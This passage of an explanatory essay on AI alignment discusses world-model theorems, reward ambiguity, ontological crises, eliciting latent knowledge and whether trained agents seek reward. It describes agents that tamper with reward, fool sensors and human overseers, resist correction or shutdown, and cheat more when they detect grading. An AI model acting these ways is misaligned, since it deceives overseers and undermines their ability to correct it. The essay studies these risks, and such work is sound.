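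The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the agent gets a point for correctly forecasting rain or dry weather. Researchers cover the barometer and tell the agent that they will force the pressure down with probability q, and will otherwise keep the weather dry. If low pressure causes rain with an unknown probability x, the chance of rain is q × x, and the best forecast changes from dry to rain when q × x passes 0.5. If the agent's forecast changes at q = 0.625, researchers can infer that x is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

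Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, the best choices under all such changes determine the causal diagram of everything that affects the outcome, along with its probabilities. The choices of a nearly perfect agent determine an approximate diagram, which may leave out weak causes. Choosing well under all such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Transition probabilities usually don't determine which of two things that change at the same moment causes the other.

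The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the part of the world that matters for the outcome. That fits weather forecasts but not Breakout, where each move changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they have not proved it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is robust to changes in every variable. Even a very strong player can fall far short of that, as KataGo's losses to a weak but specialised opponent show. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data fit two causal diagrams equally well, the agent may never learn the right one.

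### Whether the policy contains a readable model

The word "contain" in the title of the 2025 paper suggests a stronger claim than the proof supports. The theorem shows that a researcher can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that any part of the network stores the number 0.7 or that the network uses such a number to plan.

An agent could consist of a gigantic table that lists a first move for every goal. For the lever goals, the entries change from "right" to "left" at 70, so the table determines the probability. But no entry contains that probability, and the table never predicts anything. The researcher's procedure turns the entries into a model. Cifuentes's example of a world where everything looks the same strengthens this objection, because an agent there can qualify as having a world model while moving at random after its first step.

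Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Zhu similarly notes that a policy may have to capture some of an environment's dynamics even if it was trained without explicit world modelling.

A partial reply is that no real agent could be such a table. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that a network of realistic size could not store a separate answer for each. It has to calculate its moves from something more compact, and a set of predictions is an obvious candidate. Researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban. But this reply only makes an internal model likely, and a compact model can still be in a form that no current probe can read.

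Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. Their procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the network's weights secret. Three things stand in the way:

- Even the test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of questions.
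- The researchers must be able to state the goals in terms of known states, so the procedure does not solve ontology identification, the problem of finding in a system's own concepts the things that people's goals refer to.
- The agent has to pursue whatever goal it receives. If it were secretly pursuing another one, the estimates could be wrong.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The world-model theorem recovers an agent's knowledge of its environment when its goal is known, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from behaviour when the environment is known. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the behaviour is optimal and describes every reward function that would make it so.

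In the simplest case, where the reward depends only on the current state, a reward function fits if this condition holds in every state:

average V after the chosen action ≥ average V after any other action

V is the expected return from the next state onwards. Songhwai Oh's derivation, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the fact that the best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted later return. The immediate reward is the same for every action here, so only the later return affects which action is best.

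An inequality like this rules out some reward functions but usually leaves infinitely many. Suppose an agent at a fork turns right, and either path ends the game. A reward of 1 on the right and 0 on the left fits this choice, and so does 100 on the right and 99 on the left. A reward of 0 everywhere fits this and any other behaviour, since it makes every action equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best. More observations can remove much of the rest. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin to distinguish between two goals that fit the training levels equally well. But this works only if the observer already knows that the agent chooses the best actions for its goal, and people often don't choose the best actions for theirs, nor do most trained networks.

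### The rational agent and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They also assume the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, so no further observation can help.

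Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. At least four pairs fit this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | likes tea and gets it |
| Anti-rational, picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | dislikes tea and always chooses badly |
| Always picks tea, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | has no preference, only a habit |
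| Always picks tea, whatever the reward | 0 | 1 | prefers coffee but has a habit of choosing tea |

The first two rows are a rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so the two agents make the same choice in every situation and environment. The last two rows illustrate the more general point that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

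A preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, though it does solve the one posed by the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. A program can turn (p, R) into its opposite by reversing two signs. If the first description takes 10,000 bits, the second takes perhaps a few dozen more, which is far too small a difference to decide between them.

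The pair with a fixed habit and no preferences does even better on this measure. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the complete policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the policy's. The habit pair consists of the policy and almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person would also have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, so simplicity would count against the realistic account. They support this claim with evidence about human psychology and call it a conjecture. The results also require a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any pair could have the shortest description.

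All four pairs in the table predict the same behaviour, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for working out what the person will order, but it matters a great deal to an assistant that tries to serve the person's interests. If the assistant settled on the anti-rational pair, it would keep tea away from someone who likes it. If it can't rule out any reward function, then for every policy it might follow, there is a reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst case possible.

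People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. One is that people don't dislike everything they choose, which seems absurd to doubt but is still an assumption about how people turn goals into choices. With enough of these assumptions, we can still learn about people's goals from their behaviour.

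Researchers also have evidence about an AI system other than its behaviour. AlphaZero's designers wrote its search code and know that it favours moves with high values, which rules out the anti-rational reading for that part of the program. A network that turns pixels directly into actions has no comparable hand-written planner.

### Knowledge and goals

Under these assumptions, we can infer much more about an agent's knowledge of the world from its broad competence than we can about its goals. A false belief about the lever lowers an agent's chance of success at some of the goals it might receive, so an agent that does well at all of them can't act on such a belief. Having a different goal doesn't lower its chance of success in this way, because success is measured against whatever goal the agent has. An agent trying to get the door open 70 times in 100 pulls and an agent trying to prevent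 this both need to know how often the lever works.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the world-model theorem assumes that the agent competently pursues known goals, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. If observers could assume that an agent was competent at a single unknown goal, they could rule out many candidate goals, though Ng and Russell's inequalities would still leave many others. If they knew neither the goal nor how competent the agent was, the world-model theorem would not apply, so they could not use it to infer the agent's knowledge either.

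## Arguments about goals and unprogrammed concepts

The systems described so far mostly play games, where the rules or the score define success. Outside games, people want results that involve things in the world, such as patients, bridges or diamonds. Some AI safety researchers argue that it is especially hard to give such a goal to a system that formed its own concepts. Their argument has five steps:

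1. A goal such as "keep the diamond safe" refers to an object, so a system can pursue it reliably only if something inside the system stands for that object.
2. In a hand-coded program, a programmer creates this item and labels it. Samuel's checkers program had a number for the advantage in pieces, and Samuel attached the goal to it.
3. A system that learns from raw input forms its own representations, and nobody labels them. It may have none that matches "diamond", or several that each match partly.
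4. Further learning can change these representations, so a goal attached to one of them may stop referring to the diamond.
5. Designers will therefore be tempted to attach the goal to something they can locate, such as the camera image or the reward, and either can look right when the diamond is gone.

AlphaZero offers some support for steps 3 and 4, because a probe for one Stockfish concept became less accurate as the program grew stronger. The main disputes are about how much learned concepts differ from human ones and what an agent will do if its training depends on a signal instead of the object itself.

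### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc named the problem in step 4 an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it is not obvious how it should evaluate anything.

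He also worked through a tiny case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. To carry the goal over, de Blanc computes the value of each new square from the old ones:

value of a new square = Σ φ(old square | new square) × value of the old square

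Here φ (phi) is the probability that a new square corresponds to a given old one. A program searches for this translation and for one in the opposite direction. With a good pair, starting from either model, the agent can translate its position into the other, predict the effect of a step there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as the original model.

In the best of ten runs, the ends corresponded to the ends, and the middle square of the five corresponded about equally to the two middle squares of the four. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would want.

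The result looks less reassuring if the agent's goal is changed slightly, to standing in the second square from the left. The same translation would then give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The 0.5 is a by-product of the method, since nobody decided that the middle square was half as good.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also starts from an ontology that a programmer wrote and understood. An agent trained from pixels has no such starting point, so its designers would face the problem from the beginning, not only when the agent revises its model of physics.

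### Carbon atoms and diamonds

*Ontology identification*, an article first published on the website Arbital, tries to remove every other difficulty. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power and a seemingly precise goal, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the agent's model represents every atom as a number for its type, with carbon as type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A programmer can then write a function that counts each 6 followed by exactly four 6s. This works as long as the model consists of atoms. When the agent learns nuclear physics, its best model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and the function has no 6s to count. Nate Soares uses the same example in *The Value Learning Problem* and points out that the agent might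 then be indifferent between all outcomes.

If the designers instead allow only models in which the world is made of atoms, the agent has to explain the results of quantum experiments some other way. The simplest explanation left might be that a gigantic computer made of ordinary atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

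A sensible agent would conclude that carbon had been "nuclei with six protons" all along. But according to the article, nobody has a formula for this kind of reinterpretation, and some cases require a judgement about values. One such case is whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than the common form. People face a similar question when they learn that chimpanzees have many, but not all, of a person's mental abilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will constantly have to extend human concepts to new situations. He expects advanced systems to become able to do this well, and is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to.

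The example is relevant even though its physics is deliberately unrealistic, because a real agent would probably change its representation of diamonds much earlier, when it found a more efficient way to compute with them. Neural networks change their representations throughout training without any new physics.

One proposed solution is to restrict the agent to models written in a language of objects, causes and categories that people can search. If "diamond" turned out to be category 803,844 in the best model, designers could attach the goal to that category. Another proposal is to have the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would then need a concept of "programmer" that still works after the same changes to its model.

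### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), moved the problem closer to machine learning. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor uses the images so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a second network learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video the second network rates as good.

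A video of a diamond on its pedestal looks good even if a thief has taken the diamond and put a photo of it in front of the lens. A search over enough complicated plans may find one that produces this video without protecting the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favour plans that fool all of them.

The photo makes the camera keep showing a diamond, so a predictor that correctly predicts this must represent the photo in some way. The designers could therefore add a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the right answer.

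Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
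| A thief takes it behind an undetectable photo | no | yes | yes |

The training data can include only cases like the first two. Adding cases like the third would favor the human simulator, because the person's answer is wrong and the simulator would match it. Even rare mistakes have this effect. If people mislabel one case in 1,000, the direct translator disagrees with 0.1% of the labels, while the human simulator matches them all.

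This is the same problem as in CoinRun, with "report the truth" in place of the coin and "report what people would believe" in place of the end of the level. It is harder to fix because nobody can supply the right label in the third row, whereas Langosco and colleagues knew where the coin was and could move it.

ARC offered prizes for solutions and published counterexamples to many of them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict without the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator barely uses that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that a bad reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would vary a lot but contain no information about the theft.

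These counterexamples show that a training method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted a method that works in the worst case. They also thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Someone who needs only a method that works on the networks people actually build has good reason to run experiments before giving up. But a successful experiment would need cases where the researchers know the truth and the people labeling the data don't.

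### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if a network's concepts resembled ours. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that some correct mapping exists, because the predictor's model and the human one reflect the same reality. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, makes a stronger claim with his natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture almost everything about them that matters to someone across the room. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner to discover such summaries, because they contain the information useful for prediction at a distance. If "diamond" and "person" are such summaries, a capable system will probably have concepts close to them, however it was trained.

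Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and that even vision models and language models do so as both get larger. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by describing images, text and sounds as partial observations of one underlying world.

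One way to measure how similarly vision and language models represent things is to take 1,000 captioned photos. For each photo, researchers find the ten other photos that the vision model represents most similarly. They then do the same for its caption, using the language model. If two of the ten captions belong to photos on the first list, the overlap is 0.2, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

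Their explanation relies on how often things occur together:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. If 10% of scenes contain a dog, 5% contain a lead and 4% contain both, the ratio is 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 8 and the PMI is ln 8, or about 2.1. Dogs and leads go together in both photos and sentences, so a network trained on photos and one trained on sentences could end up with similar representations without any shared data if both learn PMI values.

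Critics have questioned both the measurements and the interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure overlap between neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a re-examination by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that some of the apparent convergence may be chance correlation, which becomes more common as the space of possible correlations expands. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations are similar but objects to the Platonic reading, because a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation and so can't be what the representations are converging to.

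For safety, the most relevant criticism is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network receives an image of a diamond or of a perfect fake. The pattern could stand for "diamond" or for "diamond or perfect fake", and *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that methods based on correlation can't settle which. Two networks that both confuse diamonds with fakes would get a very high similarity score, even though neither would be much use for identifying real diamonds.

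Vision and language models also learn from photos that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write, so their agreement is weak evidence about an agent trained only on its own experience. The human chess concepts found in AlphaZero are better evidence, although AlphaZero was trained with the same pieces and rules that people use. The case for convergence seems strong enough to reject the idea that learned concepts must be completely alien, but it doesn't guarantee that they will match ours in the rare cases where a thief or a powerful search process is searching for a difference.

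### Rewards that arrive through sensors

Designers can avoid the search for a diamond concept by defining the goal in terms of what the agent receives. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising its future reward. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the change in the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations of the environment with any others. They argued that a perfect reward maximiser would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward forever. They argued that agents with a goal defined by observations, or with the aim of predicting well, would use it too. In their view, only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment would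 have no use for false observations.

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues later separated two ways of tampering with reward. An agent can change the program that calculates the reward or the information that the program receives. Their remedy for the first is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a robot gets one point for each piece of rubbish it puts away, and one of its plans is to rewrite the reward program so that it always outputs 100. An agent that predicts its future reward values this plan at 100. An agent that applies the current function to the predicted future values it at 0, because the robot puts no rubbish away. The remedy doesn't help if the current function gets its information from a camera that the robot can cover. It can also give the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting the function later.

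Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give the most alarming version of the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in front of the camera.

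An agent that plans well under uncertainty has a reason to test which hypothesis is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6 and the discount rate is 0.99. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 at every step from then on, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. If it is false, the agent loses at most 0.6 by wasting a step. The test is worth making if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%.

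The test succeeds because the reward does come through the camera. From then on, the agent does best by making sure nothing removes the paper, and people who might remove it become an obstacle. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win such a conflict, with catastrophic results. They list six assumptions and acknowledge that the conclusion could fail if one is wrong. One assumption is that the agent has no strong inductive bias towards the box hypothesis.

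### The dispute over whether agents seek reward

Alex Turner rejects the premise that trained agents will try to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep RL will not usually produce one.

His argument starts from what reward does in the simplest algorithms. In a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, the update after an action is:

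change in weights = learning rate × return × gradient of log π(action)

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability. The reward is used only during training, as part of the number that multiplies this gradient. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally.

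Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever processing led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button, because its training has strengthened responses to rubbish, not to buttons. If it can reason about itself, it may even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer puts rubbish away. People can likewise refuse an addictive drug because they know how it would change them.

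To the objection that training selects agents for getting reward, Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that coincides with reward. If the robot always worked in a blue room, training would favour "make rubbish disappear", "be near blue walls" and "get reward" to the same extent. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced animals that want food and company.

The CoinRun agent fits this account, since it ran past the point where its own critic's estimate of the return was highest.

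Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradients, which learn without a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other RL algorithms. MuZero is a good example, because its search favours moves with a high predicted return. But even MuZero can act only on the reward it predicts. If it had never tampered with anything in training, the reward it predicted for tampering would depend on how the network generalised, which is the question Cohen and colleagues tried to answer with their two hypotheses.

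*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning, which resolves part of the disagreement. An agent that stops training before people use it has only the first kind of goal during use, while one that never stops learning has both. Reward may therefore keep shaping the second agent's aims as it discovers new ways to obtain reward.

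A language model's training text explains what reward is, so a thought like "this will get a high reward" can occur before RL begins, and RL can then strengthen it. Turner accepts this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he maintains that most of the cheating in today's models is different. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to do the task, but it hasn't necessarily tried to control the reward. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a version of Claude step by step from mild exploits to rewriting its own reward function. It rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

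That is evidence against a strong drive to seek reward in that model, though a low rate could also mean that it rarely recognised the opportunity. Hacker Opus cheated far more when there were signs of grading, which is harder to reconcile with Turner's original view.

A decisive experiment would have to separate the reward from the task. Turner's suggested standard is that, after ordinary RL with no instruction to maximise reward, a system chooses more reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The system would need to understand where its reward comes from; otherwise, its failure to tamper would be weak evidence against reward-seeking. To find out whether RL alone was responsible, researchers would also have to repeat the test on a system that was not trained on text about AI systems seeking reward. They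 would also need to test both a model-free agent and one that plans with predicted rewards, because each side of the debate may be right about a different design.

What developers should do depends on what the model wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that a model that wants only a high score from a grader would be easy to satisfy, because developers could give it that score as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. This wouldn't satisfy an agent like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, which wants to secure its reward forever.

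### The safety case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton also argue that agents which learn mainly from their own experience could be safe. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose basing rewards on measured results rather than on a person's judgement of a plan beforehand. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and a language tutor's on exam results.

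A second learning process would choose how to combine these signals. If a user asked to get fitter, a network would pick a suitable mixture, and the user's later satisfaction or discomfort would adjust it. This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see three advantages. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or society changes, and it can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its designers don't have to get the reward right the first time, because the reward can be corrected in response to signs of human concern, long before a factory agent, for example, turns the Earth's resources into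 paperclips. Finally, experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues give some support to the second point, because continued feedback prevented lasting exploits. However, those agents had no way to influence the annotators.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of agents like these, agrees that they are probably the future of AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed safeguards would fail. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it includes signs of happiness, the agent can force or manipulate people into showing them. Adjusting the mix of reward signals doesn't help if every available mix rewards something terrible when a capable agent maximises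 it.

He accepts that correction by trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, notice it going in circles in a lagoon, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off or altered like any other obstacle. It could behave well until developers could no longer correct it.

Byrnes thinks human data matters so much because a language model learns during pre-training to produce what a person would have written next, so it picks up many human habits directly, including kindness. An agent trained by experience learns to predict people by observing them, but it can do this without caring about them, just as a hunter can predict a deer. Most people care about others because something in the brain's reward system makes it feel worthwhile, and nobody yet knows how that part works. Without a substitute for it, Byrnes expects a powerful experience-trained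 agent to be indifferent to human welfare and to cooperate only when doing so benefits it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, which makes it harder to express what they mean.

His examples of exploits are convincing, but they don't prove that every possible reward can be exploited. His prediction of indifference also assumes an agent far more capable than any trained this way so far. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since many people are both capable and kind. Silver and Sutton's plan could work well for years and still fail in the way he describes, so early success would not settle the disagreement.

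### How human-like safe motivations need to be

Carlsmith is less pessimistic about alien minds than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would create a world of no value to people. He replies to them in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he published in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic.

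One of his replies applies only to systems trained on human data. Language models need concepts such as "honesty" and "harmlessness" early in training, before anyone tries to shape their motives. Having these concepts doesn't ensure that the models will be honest, but it makes it easier for training to attach a motive to the right concept. Evolution couldn't do this with genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. A system trained only on its own experience would be more like those early humans. It would also start without the concepts of cheating and reward that language models learn from text, so training without human data removes some risks as well as this advantage.

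Carlsmith's other reply could apply to any system. An agent that optimises the whole future has to value almost exactly the right things, because extreme optimisation magnifies small errors. Carlsmith proposes the more modest aim of an agent that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Such an agent only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes errors a person wouldn't, and an agent could likewise refuse reliably for reasons that seem strange to us.

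He admits that strange motives make an agent's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people. The comparison with image classifiers is also weaker for an agent that searches for plans, because it might find the exceptions to its own rules without any opponent, whereas it took a specialised opponent to find the flaw in KataGo's judgement.

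On balance, the lack of human data probably makes a system harder to align, mainly because designers would have fewer familiar concepts to work with and couldn't count on inherited habits. But Silver and Sutton write of agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, and their example, AlphaProof, started with human proofs. Such an agent would begin with human concepts and revise them over years of learning, which could lead to the crisis de Blanc described. Researchers could start to measure now whether its concepts of honesty and harm would keep their meaning, by training language models on long streams of experience and testing those concepts along the way.
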